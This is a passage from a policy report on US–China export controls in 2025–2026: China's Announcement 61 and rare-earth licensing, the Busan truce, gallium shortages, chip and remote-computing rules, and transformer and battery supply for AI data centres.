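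The result for the complete tool assumes that the company counts only the dysprosium. If it had to count the whole magnet, the share would be 0.12% and the tool would need a licence. The notice supports the narrower calculation, because it compares the value of the listed raw materials with the value of the product. The result also assumes that MOFCOM would assess the tool as a single product. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), companies would have to test each "independently usable item". The notice doesn't explain when a module inside a larger machine counts as one. The company could ask MOFCOM by email, but that would tell Beijing about the machine and possibly about its customer.

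As the exporter, the Dutch company would have to apply for a licence to ship the replacement module. It would file the same documents as a Chinese exporter: the sales contract, a technical description, proof of who would use the module and how, and proof of identity for its representatives. MOFCOM could ask for more. The Chinese magnet maker would have needed its own licence under the April rule to ship the magnets to the Netherlands.

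If the company also filed documents in another language, the Chinese version would be authoritative. The factory would have to promise not to change the module's use or pass it on without permission. Because the factory makes 5-nanometre chips, MOFCOM would review the case individually under Article 4.

The usual limit of 45 working days (about nine weeks) would apply, but it excludes time MOFCOM spends consulting experts or inspecting the exporter or the user, so the wait could be much longer. A chip factory that goes nine weeks without a machine loses far more than the price of the module. Toolmakers could reduce the risk by keeping spare parts near their customers or by applying for a general licence, which can last up to three years. But a general licence requires a record of past exports, which a foreign company new to the Chinese system might not have.

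The company would also have to give the factory a Declaration of Compliance stating what percentage of the product's value comes from controlled Chinese rare earths. If the factory later exported the module, it would have to pass on its own declaration. These declarations would create a paper trail from the Chinese supplier to the final user.

### Comparison with the American rules

MOFCOM copied much of the structure of Announcement 61 from American export controls. The 0.1% test follows the American de minimis rule, and the technology test follows the foreign direct product rule. But the two systems cover different products and countries.

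| | American rules | Announcement 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum controlled content | Usually 25% of value, 10% in some cases, zero for certain chip tools | 0.1% of value |
| Foreign products made with controlled technology | Some advanced chips, chip tools and other goods | Listed rare-earth materials, magnets, magnet parts and sputtering targets |
| Destinations | Strictest for China and a few other countries | Every country except China |
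| Listed organisations | More than 1,100 in mainland China, plus affiliates | 82, plus affiliates |

The 0.1% threshold is 250 times lower than the usual American one. But Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that the American threshold was already zero for advanced lithography machines. The contents of a product matter as much as the percentage, because American chips and software often make up a large share of a machine's value, while a few grams of dysprosium rarely do.

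Cui calls the October rules a reciprocal response rather than an escalation. He says China has export controls on about 900 items, while the United States has them on more than 3,000, and that China's extraterritorial controls cover only certain rare earths. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, disagrees. By Cui's account, Doshi argues that an equivalent American rule would require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of a chip made with American technology.

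Cui is right that the list of products was much shorter. But the number of entries is a poor measure of economic importance, because one entry can cover a chemical that only a few hobbyists use or a magnet that thousands of factories need. Doshi's comparison also overstates the Chinese rule, which did not apply to most products made with Chinese rare earths. Still, Announcement 61 was an escalation in one respect. It would have required a Dutch company to ask Beijing before sending parts to Taiwan or Germany, whereas the American chip rules mainly restrict sales to China and a few other destinations.

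### Whether the rule covered AI chips

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the rule gave China control over "the entire global supply chain", according to Axios' *Bessent says China "can't be trusted" as trade fight escalates* (2025). At a press conference transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Bessent Floats Longer Tariff Truce for China Rare Earth Delay*, an American official said that, for example, a company making a smartphone in South Korea would need Chinese approval to sell it to Australia, because the phone's chips might contain Chinese rare earths. The Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes expected longer waits and more refusals for AI chips.

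MOFCOM replied on 16 October that the controls on foreign-made goods were "strictly limited" to magnets, related components, sputtering targets and similar products already on its control list. Pekingnology published the transcript in *MOFCOM's Q&A today on Bessent, Greer, APEC talks, Nexperia, etc* (2025).

The notice supports MOFCOM's position on finished chips, which are not on either list. The second list includes sputtering targets but not the thin films that chipmakers produce from them. It has a clause for parts that contain controlled magnets, but no similar clause for products that contain material from a target.

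The Declaration of Compliance leaves some doubt, because its standard wording refers to any independently usable item with more than 0.1% controlled content. But even under that wording, an AI accelerator would fall well below the 0.1% threshold. Suppose a chip of eight square centimetres were covered with a film of pure scandium a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film would weigh about 2.4 milligrams and, at $100 a gram, would be worth 24 cents, while 0.1% of a $30,000 accelerator is $30.

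Data-centre equipment with magnets comes closer to the threshold. Suppose a $250 hard drive contains 15 grams of magnets that are 1% dysprosium. At $500 a kilogram, the dysprosium is worth about 8 cents, or 0.03% of the drive's price, so the drive would need no licence. But the same dysprosium would make up 1.5% of the value of the $5 part that moves the drive's arm. A company that made these parts in one country and assembled the drives in another would need a licence for the parts.

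The American warnings were therefore wrong about most finished electronics but partly right about the supply chain behind them. Beijing could not have used Announcement 61 to stop Nvidia from selling accelerators made in Taiwan, but it could have delayed the sputtering targets and spare parts that TSMC needs to make them. Geopolitechs reported that, according to a person familiar with the company, the toolmaker ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for help.

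The controls on parts could also have favoured Chinese manufacturers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, MOFCOM's guidance on the April rule let Chinese companies export electronic components or products made from controlled magnets without a licence. If MOFCOM had kept that exemption, a Chinese factory could have sent such a component directly to South Korea without a licence, while a Japanese factory that used Chinese dysprosium might have needed one. Toolmakers would then have had a reason to buy more finished components from China.

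### What Beijing could trace and whom it could punish

MOFCOM suspended all six announcements on 7 November 2025. Only Announcement 62 and the controls on Chinese-made goods in Announcement 61 had taken effect by then, and they were in force for about four weeks. Nobody has therefore seen how foreign companies would have responded to the controls on foreign-made goods.

Chinese material would have been easiest to trace at the start of the supply chain. Chinese exporters already had to tell MOFCOM who would use their magnets, and Announcement 61 required them to declare the final destination and issue the first compliance form. After that, Beijing would have depended on foreign companies to pass the form along. A Japanese magnet maker might melt Chinese dysprosium together with recycled metal. A customs officer in Rotterdam would have no reason to check a motor for a Chinese licence.

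China's near-monopoly on refining dysprosium and terbium would have made up for some of this, because MOFCOM could have assumed that a magnet contained Chinese metal unless the seller proved otherwise. BIS already makes a similar presumption about the chips inside chipmaking tools.

Qiu warns of fines of five to ten times the value of an illegal sale, but Beijing would have struggled to collect them from a company with no property in China. Inspections abroad would also have required cooperation. China forbids its own companies to accept export-control inspections by foreign governments without permission, and other governments could adopt the same rule against Chinese inspectors.

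A more credible punishment is to cut off supplies. Under the 2024 regulation, MOFCOM can put a foreign buyer on its watch list for refusing to cooperate with a check. If it finds a violation, it can move the buyer to the control list and forbid Chinese exporters from selling that buyer controlled goods. The threat is strong against a magnet maker that buys all its dysprosium from China, or a toolmaker that also has Chinese customers to lose, but much weaker against an American defence company that already cannot get Chinese rare earths. It would also weaken as companies found other suppliers, which is one reason Announcements 56 and 62 mattered to Beijing.

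Some evidence suggests that companies would have obeyed the rules. Soon after the April rule, Beijing sent letters to South Korean makers of transformers, batteries, displays and other products. According to South Korean media reports cited by Geopolitechs, the letters told them to stop exporting equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military and its contractors, and warned of sanctions. Yttrium traders also avoided American customers because they feared losing their Chinese suppliers. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes Announcement 61 as the first formal use of extraterritorial jurisdiction in Chinese export controls, but Beijing had already been pressuring companies abroad for months.

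Compliance would probably have been uneven. Large companies with business in China would have applied for licences, while small traders could have ignored the rule and hoped to avoid detection. The large companies matter more for AI hardware because only a few firms make advanced chipmaking tools. But MOFCOM would have needed to process applications from around the world when it was already slow to approve those from Chinese exporters. It promised general licences and exemptions and said it would approve all compliant civilian applications, but its record since April gave foreign buyers little reason to rely on that promise.

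### The American tariff threat

On 10 October, the day after the announcements, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November or sooner. He also threatened export controls on "critical software" and suggested he might cancel a planned meeting with President Xi.

The software threat was potentially broader than the May 2025 restrictions on chip-design programs, because Chinese companies also use American software to run factories, databases and engineering projects.

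MOFCOM answered on 12 October that China did not want a trade war but was not afraid of one. It accused Washington of a double standard, because American export controls had long applied to foreign-made products.

At a press conference on 15 October, Greer called the Chinese rules a "global supply-chain power grab" and said that the United States and its allies would not accept them. But he and Bessent also stressed that Washington did not want to escalate, according to Reuters' *US officials blast China's actions on rare earths* (2025). Greer said that China had not yet implemented the new system, and Bessent raised the possibility of a longer tariff truce if Beijing delayed it.

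## The truce from November 2025 to December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend most of the measures behind the October crisis. Their negotiators had worked out the terms in Kuala Lumpur a few days earlier. The agreement was to last a year, and the two governments later extended it into January 2027. It stopped the escalation, but American buyers of gallium and yttrium got little relief.

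### Two accounts of one agreement

Washington and Beijing published separate accounts of the deal and never released a joint text. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* found the two accounts "generally consistent". They agree on the main exchange, in which the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China would suspend the rules it had announced on 9 October. Each side would also suspend its measures against the other's shipping industry. Washington would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and keep a further 24 points suspended.

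The US and Chinese accounts differ widely on export licences. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which the White House described as the "de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) did not mention general licences, gallium or germanium. It said only that China would suspend the October measures and "study and refine specific plans".

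Beijing gave up more than two years of controls for American buyers by the American account, but only three weeks of them by the Chinese one. The American wording is also uncertain. Two days after the White House published its account, The Japan Times (2025) reported that the licences would remove controls from April 2025 and October 2022. China had no controls on these metals in 2022, so the White House probably corrected the date later.

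The promise also covered the suppliers of American companies "around the world". A licence that covered only shipments to the United States would do little for companies in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that make parts for AI hardware.

Even if China had issued all the licences that the White House described, it would have kept the power to withdraw them.

It is less clear whether the truce covers the April 2025 licensing rule. According to the White House, China agreed to suspend or remove all the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 4 March 2025. The April rule seems to fit that description, since MOFCOM announced it two days after Trump's tariffs. But MOFCOM had always justified the rule on national security grounds, so by its own reasoning the rule was not a countermeasure and China did not have to withdraw it.

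Other American claims have only vague equivalents in China's account. The White House said China would buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year and end its investigations of American semiconductor companies. MOFCOM mentioned more farm trade and "individual cases involving relevant enterprises". One of those cases was probably Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips. China had blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories after the Dutch government took control of it, and the White House said Beijing would allow those exports to resume.

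MOFCOM then did somewhat more than it had announced. On 7 November it suspended the six October announcements, and two days later it suspended the clause of Announcement 46 under which it refused gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. Pillsbury pointed out that neither notice mentioned general licences, but the firm noted reports that China was considering a "validated end-user" system to ease exports to American companies that do not supply the military. In December 2025 Reuters reported that three Chinese magnet makers had received the first general licences, so the American account had some basis, at least for magnets.

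### What each side suspended

The table shows the main export controls as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Imposed by | Status | Suspension ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 rules (Announcements 55 to 58, 61 and 62) | China | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| Refusal of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to US buyers, and stricter checks on graphite | China | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
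| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | China | In force | – |
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | China | In force | – |
| Licences for indium, tungsten and three other metals (February 2025) | China | In force | – |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | China | In force | – |
| Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | United States | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools (since 2022) | United States | In force, looser for some chips | – |
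| Rule on remote computing (November 2026) | United States | In force | – |

Most of the measures that China and the United States suspended were only weeks old, but the gallium clause had applied for eleven months. China kept the older controls that had caused the magnet shortage in 2025, and the United States kept its older controls on selling the best AI chips to China.

The first suspensions were to end in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the two countries had agreed to extend the truce to 10 January, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). Both governments put the extension into effect on 9 November. The American notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), has the same end date as the Chinese one. China's extension was part of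 a wider suspension of tariffs and trade countermeasures, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026).

The gallium clause has a later end date because its first suspension also ended later, on 27 November. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that MOFCOM added two months to that date as well. The 17-day gap therefore dates from 2025 and is unlikely to be a new tactic.

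China's October rules and the US Affiliates Rule are due to return on the same day unless each government extends its suspension. The Affiliates Rule would again restrict thousands of Chinese companies. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) calls the short extension a reminder that Beijing controls whether the relief continues, but Washington has the same control over the relief it gives China.

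In November 2025 MOFCOM said China and the United States would keep discussing what should follow the one-year pause in the Affiliates Rule, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). A year later they had agreed only to extend the pause by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said it will consider public comments on the rule when it writes future rules, so a revised version may eventually replace the current one.

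### Gallium after the ban

Even after China suspended its gallium ban, the price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price in China held steady. The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, so a few large shipments from China would have noticeably lowered the price elsewhere. Hart and Funaiole concluded in May 2026 that Chinese exports had not meaningfully resumed.

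Some of the price increase may have come from companies stockpiling. But exports of gallium metal from China, which had collapsed in 2025, did not recover in early 2026, according to Chinese customs data. American customs recorded only one shipment from China after March 2025, of about three kilograms.

The most direct evidence comes from AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers and operates in China and the United States. It reported that it had generally received permits to export to Asia and Europe, but none for its American gallium arsenide customers, whom it said the authorities treated as "dual use" customers. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier of gallium, also said that Chinese restrictions were still limiting supply and that it could not find enough scrap to recycle more.

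Hart and Funaiole consider four explanations. MOFCOM may have a backlog of applications, or it may worry that the gallium will end up in American radars. It may want to keep gallium cheap and plentiful for Chinese makers of power chips. Or Beijing may be holding back supply as leverage in negotiations.

Concern about military use explains AXT's experience better than a backlog does, because the company got permits for some destinations and none for another. The ban on exports to American military users is still in force, and a company that makes wafers for data links may also make them for radar. MOFCOM would have to be sure where each wafer ends up before granting a permit, and it is easier to refuse one.

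That concern does not fully explain why so little metal reached Japan or Germany. China may also have feared that buyers there would resell it to American customers. Industrial policy is another possible reason, since China seems more willing to export wafers than the metal that foreign competitors could use to make them, though AXT is only one example. It is harder to confirm or rule out that China slowed licensing to gain bargaining power, because slow licensing gives Beijing leverage whatever its original purpose and does China little harm.

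### Rare earths after the truce

The truce did not change the April 2025 rule, so exporters of the seven rare earths it covers still need a licence for each shipment unless they hold a general one. Magnet exports had largely recovered before the Busan meeting, although American imports generally stayed below 2024 levels. The first general licences helped some exporters further. But the European price of yttrium oxide more than quadrupled in the first year of the truce, and scandium licences were slow to arrive.

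In May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that China would address American concerns about supplies of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, confirming that the shortages had continued. Six months earlier, the White House had said that China was in effect removing its controls on rare earths. If China had removed them, the United States would have had little reason to negotiate over yttrium again.

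Two of the four metals, indium and neodymium, are surprising. China also controls indium, but it was not among the materials for which the White House had announced general licences. China has never required a licence for neodymium on its own, though customs checks had delayed uncontrolled magnets in 2025. American companies may therefore have struggled to get a metal that China did not formally control.

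### Nvidia's H200

Neither government's account of the Busan agreement mentions AI accelerators. But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the Rubin chips that were to follow.

The H200 was a large step up from the H20, the chip over which the two governments had argued in the summer. American export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is

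1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H20's rating is about 2,400, less than a sixth of that. The H200 also has faster memory than the H100, which the United States had kept out of China since 2022.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the offer into its rules. It had previously presumed that it would deny licences for such chips, but it would now review applications case by case for chips with a rating below 21,000. It also limited each seller's shipments to China to half of what the seller supplied to American customers. Nvidia still needed a licence, so Washington could still stop the sales.

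It is unclear whether Beijing gave anything in return. In July 2025 the Commerce Secretary said that the H20 was part of a deal over magnets. The H200 decision came when the truce was already in force, and no similar statement links it to the truce. The administration had other reasons to allow the sales, including revenue and the argument that Chinese developers should depend on American chips rather than Huawei's.

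### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). The May visit to Beijing was the first by an American president since 2017.

The White House presented the metals as part of a larger package. China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, in addition to the soybeans. The two leaders also set up a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade. The Board of Trade is to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", a category that seems to exclude advanced chips and probably the export-controlled metals.

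The wording on minerals was much weaker than the wording on aircraft. China would "address" American concerns, with no quantities, dates or licences specified. Yttrium oxide shipments to the United States resumed in July, perhaps because of the summit, but they had been just as irregular before it.

China also agreed to address concerns about its restrictions on selling equipment and technology for processing rare earths. It had already suspended the restrictions on both that it announced in October 2025, but the truce left in place its 2023 ban on exporting much of its refining technology. A company building a refinery in Texas could therefore get Chinese equipment, such as mixing tanks, more easily than Chinese expertise in running it.

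Xi visited the White House in September. The clearest trade result was the two-month extension, which Washington and Beijing formalised in November (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). By October the two governments had also made progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (PBS News, 2026, *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI*).

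### China's draft controls on AI and chip design

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, banning 14 and restricting 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

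The bans would apply to the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data, and to AI agents built for national defence, government or critical infrastructure. Few foreign companies would have expected to buy either. The restrictions could affect far more users, because they would cover models with at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training) and models with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

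Chinese developers often publish their models for anyone to download. If officials treated publication as an export, foreign companies could lose access to future versions, though not to copies they already had.

The draft also covers design technology for some memory chips and for AI chips that combine several pieces of silicon side by side or in a stack. Such designs are especially useful in China, where companies cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits and have to get more out of older ones. The restrictions would keep that expertise in China, but they would not give Beijing much power over Nvidia or TSMC, which have their own expertise.

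MOFCOM called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). This claim is more believable than it was for the gallium ban, because the ministries published a draft first and no new American measure came just before it.

### The American rule on remote computing

A month later the United States closed a gap in its export controls that had let Chinese companies rent advanced Nvidia chips they could not buy, by using data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

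The Bureau of Industry and Security released the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency collects comments and decides whether to change it, although some news reports described it as a proposal. It took effect on 19 November, and the comment period runs to 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

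Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The bureau will decide licence applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, on the grounds that these do not pose the same threat to national security.

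"Large" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. At 15,800 each, that is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. If a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H200s to a company in Shanghai, the service needs a licence because the chips' combined TPP is 15.8 million. The operator could not avoid this by moving half of the chips to Thailand and running the two sites as one system, because the bureau adds up the chips in linked data centres.

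Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster warns that the bureau has also made contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, so operators that relied on the 2009 opinion may face questions about past business.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Factories that make advanced chips now have fewer ways to show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to place orders through companies in third countries.

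The bureau also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions, tighter chip controls and Entity List designations. MOFCOM puts similar pressure on third countries over resold gallium, but Washington has more to withhold from Malaysia or Singapore, whose data-centre industries depend on American chips.

Chip sellers and data centres must check whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The suspended Affiliates Rule would have required a similar check, so Washington has in effect restored part of it, though only for advanced chips and the data centres that use them.

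The Treasury and the National Security Council helped the Commerce Department write the rule and directed the work, according to the department's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Treasury Secretary Bessent is also a leading negotiator with China, so the rule probably did not surprise the American negotiators, even though it appeared two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen.

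### Shenzhen and the January deadline

China objected on 17 November. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

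Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. On 24 November, a week after its threat, MOFCOM extended the suspension of the gallium clause. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the extension was a sign of continued goodwill and flexibility.

In 2025 Beijing responded to the Affiliates Rule within ten days. Its restraint in 2026 may partly reflect the narrower scope of the newer American rule, which affects Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad but does not stop thousands of others from buying ordinary American goods. Beijing also had a reason to wait, because its October 2025 rules will return in January unless it extends the suspension again, so it can retaliate without writing new rules.

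If the controls returned, they would go further than in 2025, because companies in Japan or the Netherlands would have to apply the controls on foreign-made goods for the first time.

Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the main issue in Shenzhen was what it would take to extend the truce beyond January, and that the two sides might negotiate up to the deadline. The summit had not led to a new deadline by the start of December. Trump and Xi planned to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Florida.

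Two-month extensions are of limited use to companies that depend on Chinese licences. If a Chinese exporter applied on 24 November to ship gallium to an American wafer maker, MOFCOM's usual review of 45 working days would run into the last week of January, just as the suspension of the ban expires.

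## Transformers and other electrical equipment for data centres, 2021 to 2026

In 2026 American buyers waited about two and a half years for a transformer, longer than many data centres take to build. The cause was a shortage of factory capacity. None of the export controls that China announced from 2023 to 2025 covers finished transformers or switchgear. In 2026 the American government, rather than China's, was moving to restrict trade in this equipment.

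### From the grid to the chip

Suppose a new AI data centre draws 300 megawatts, about as much as 250,000 American homes. The grid delivers the power at 230,000 volts and a current of about 750 amperes. At 480 volts, a common voltage inside buildings, the same power would take about 360,000 amperes. Wires lose energy in proportion to the square of the current, so the site keeps the voltage high over as much of the distance as possible and lowers it in steps.

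The first step is the large power transformer, which has two coils of copper wire around a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first coil creates a magnetic field that reverses 120 times a second, and the changing field produces a voltage in the second coil. The ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of the turns, so going from 230,000 volts to 34,500 requires 15 turns on the second coil for every 100 on the first. A site of this size might have five such transformers.

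Switchgear is installed on both sides of the transformer. It consists of circuit breakers, switches and the relays that control them. It cuts off a faulty circuit within a few hundredths of a second, before the fault can destroy other equipment.

Distribution transformers, which sit close to the server halls, lower the voltage again to a few hundred volts. They work like the large ones but are much smaller and more standardised. If each handles 2.5 megawatts, the site needs at least 120 of them.

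The next component is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that runs the servers when the grid fails, until diesel generators start. Supplying the whole site for five minutes takes 25 megawatt-hours of batteries. Batteries store direct current, so many of these systems also contain an inverter, which turns direct current back into alternating current. Finally, converters in and around the servers lower the voltage to the roughly one volt that a processor uses. Some of these converters use gallium nitride chips.

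A large cluster of accelerators needs hundreds of thousands of optical transceivers, the modules at each end of an optical link. They carry no power to the chips, but they raise the same question about China's leverage as the electrical equipment does, because Chinese companies sell finished transceivers as well as raw materials.

### Why transformers became scarce

Each large power transformer is nearly unique. Engineers design it for the voltages at a particular site, the electrical faults it must withstand and sometimes the limits of bridges on the delivery route. Workers then wind the coils partly by hand, dry the insulation under vacuum, fill the tank with oil and test the unit at higher voltages than it will be exposed to in service. New winders take years to train, so a factory cannot quickly double its output by adding a night shift.

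A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel whose crystals line up in one direction so that the magnetic field can reverse with little energy loss. Only one company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes it in the United States. China makes more than any other country, but Japan, South Korea and Germany also have large producers.

Transformer demand rose because data centres, new factories and electric heating all need grid connections, as do new solar farms and gas plants. Demand for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid has grown 274% since 2019, and the price of power transformers has risen 77%, according to industry data cited by Chi (2026) in *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Utilities are also replacing old units, and the article puts the average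 age of American grid equipment at above 30 years.

The wait for a transformer was about 50 weeks in 2021. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in 2024 at about 120 weeks, and the wait for the largest units at up to 210 weeks. According to Chi, the wait was still more than 120 weeks in August 2026. *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), by the Climate Leadership Council, a US policy group, gives 2.5 years, or 130 weeks.

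If output is constant, the wait equals the backlog of orders divided by output. The wait grew by 70 weeks in the three years after 2021, which implies that orders exceeded production by roughly 45%. Real demand probably exceeded production by less, because some buyers placed duplicate orders with several factories to secure a place in the queue. The wait has barely changed since 2024, which suggests that orders and output are now closer but manufacturers have not reduced the backlog.

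Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply in 2025 fell short of demand by 30% for power transformers and 10% for distribution transformers. Buyers made up some of the shortfall with transformers from China. According to Wood Mackenzie data that Bloomberg reported and Chi repeats, American imports of "high-power" transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025.

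That count must include many fairly small units. If each had cost $2 million, a low price for a large power transformer, the total would have been $16 billion. Mexico sells the United States more transformers than China does and has about a third of the import market, so total imports would have been roughly $50 billion a year, which is implausible. The increase is still striking, and it happened while the United States was raising tariffs on Chinese goods.

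It is harder to say how many data centres have opened late because of transformers. The Climate Leadership Council says the shortage delays grid connections, and a site with no connection cannot run its chips. But a late project is often waiting for several things, such as a permit, a new transmission line or a gas turbine, and developers rarely say which one held them up. Some developers order transformers before they have chosen a site, so a long delivery time does not always delay the project by as much.

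### Direct and indirect exposure

The Climate Leadership Council published its analysis on 2 November 2026. It assessed direct exposure by looking at the countries that sell transformers to the United States, and indirect exposure by looking at the countries that sell parts and materials to those suppliers.

The United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers and 50% of its distribution transformers. Deseret News (2026), a Utah newspaper, cites research for Congress that gives a lower figure of 25% to 30% for finished distribution transformers. The two estimates may cover different dates, or one may count units and the other dollars.

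Mexico supplied 34% of American transformer imports by value in the year to July 2026, far more than any other country. Mexico also depends on the United States, which buys about 95% of its transformer exports. Mexican factories have a transport advantage, because a large power transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes and a buyer in Texas who orders from Mexico avoids shipping it across an ocean. The Climate Leadership Council describes the other main suppliers as established and trusted partners in North America, Asia and Europe. One is South Korea, where HD Hyundai Electric is based.

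China's direct share of US imports is therefore well below a third by value, and its share of all the equipment Americans buy is lower still. Its share of world production is much higher. A commonly quoted estimate is about 60% of the world's transformer capacity, most of which serves China's own grid. Switchgear has no comparable figure, because customs codes group data-centre breakers with household electrical panels.

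The Climate Leadership Council warns that transformers "could face the same vulnerabilities" as permanent magnets if the factories in Mexico or South Korea rely on Chinese inputs. China's control of refining affected magnet buyers, including those who never dealt with a Chinese company.

The size of this exposure depends on two numbers for each supplier: its share of American imports, and the share of its own inputs that comes from China. Suppose Mexican factories bought 30% of their core steel from China (an invented figure). Mexico's part of the exposure would then be

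0.34 × 0.30 ≈ 0.10

so about a tenth of American transformer imports, by value, would depend on Chinese steel that reaches the United States through Mexico. Adding the same product for South Korea, Canada and the rest would give the total for that input. The calculation would have to be repeated for copper wire, insulation, bushings and the switches that adjust the voltage, since a transformer that lacks any one of them cannot leave the factory.

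China probably has less leverage over transformer steel than over rare earth magnets. A motor maker cut off from Chinese rare earths has almost no other suppliers, but a Mexican transformer factory that lost its Chinese steel could turn to mills in Japan, South Korea, Germany or the United States. It would pay more and might wait months, because those mills are busy too. Still, Beijing's reported letters to South Korean transformer makers in 2025 suggest that it is at least interested in using this leverage.

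### Batteries and inverters

China's position is much stronger in batteries. It accounts for 80% or more of the world's lithium-ion battery cells and some solar components, according to IEA figures reported by Utility Dive, a power industry trade publication. China also supplied roughly two-thirds of American lithium-ion battery imports in 2024.

Data centres have some alternatives to Chinese lithium batteries. Many backup systems still use lead-acid batteries, which are heavier and wear out sooner but which American factories make in large quantities. South Korean and Japanese companies also sell lithium cells. Chinese batteries are harder to replace when operators want hours of storage, either to smooth a site's demand or to run it before its grid connection is ready. Lead-acid batteries are poorly suited to this, and the cheapest suitable lithium batteries come overwhelmingly from China.

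Batteries are also the only equipment in this group on which Beijing has tried to impose export controls. It did so in one of the October 2025 announcements that it later suspended.

The United States acted first on inverters. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they go on sale in the United States, added foreign-made power inverters to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk, so new models can no longer get approval. The list once named particular high-risk suppliers, but it now restricts whole categories of foreign technology, as Badgi (2026) notes in *The FCC Covered List*.

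The rule applies to inverters from every foreign country, but MOFCOM called it discrimination against China under a "non-discriminatory" label. The ministry demanded that the United States withdraw the measure and threatened unspecified countermeasures if it did not, according to Xinhua.

### The transceiver ban that Washington dropped

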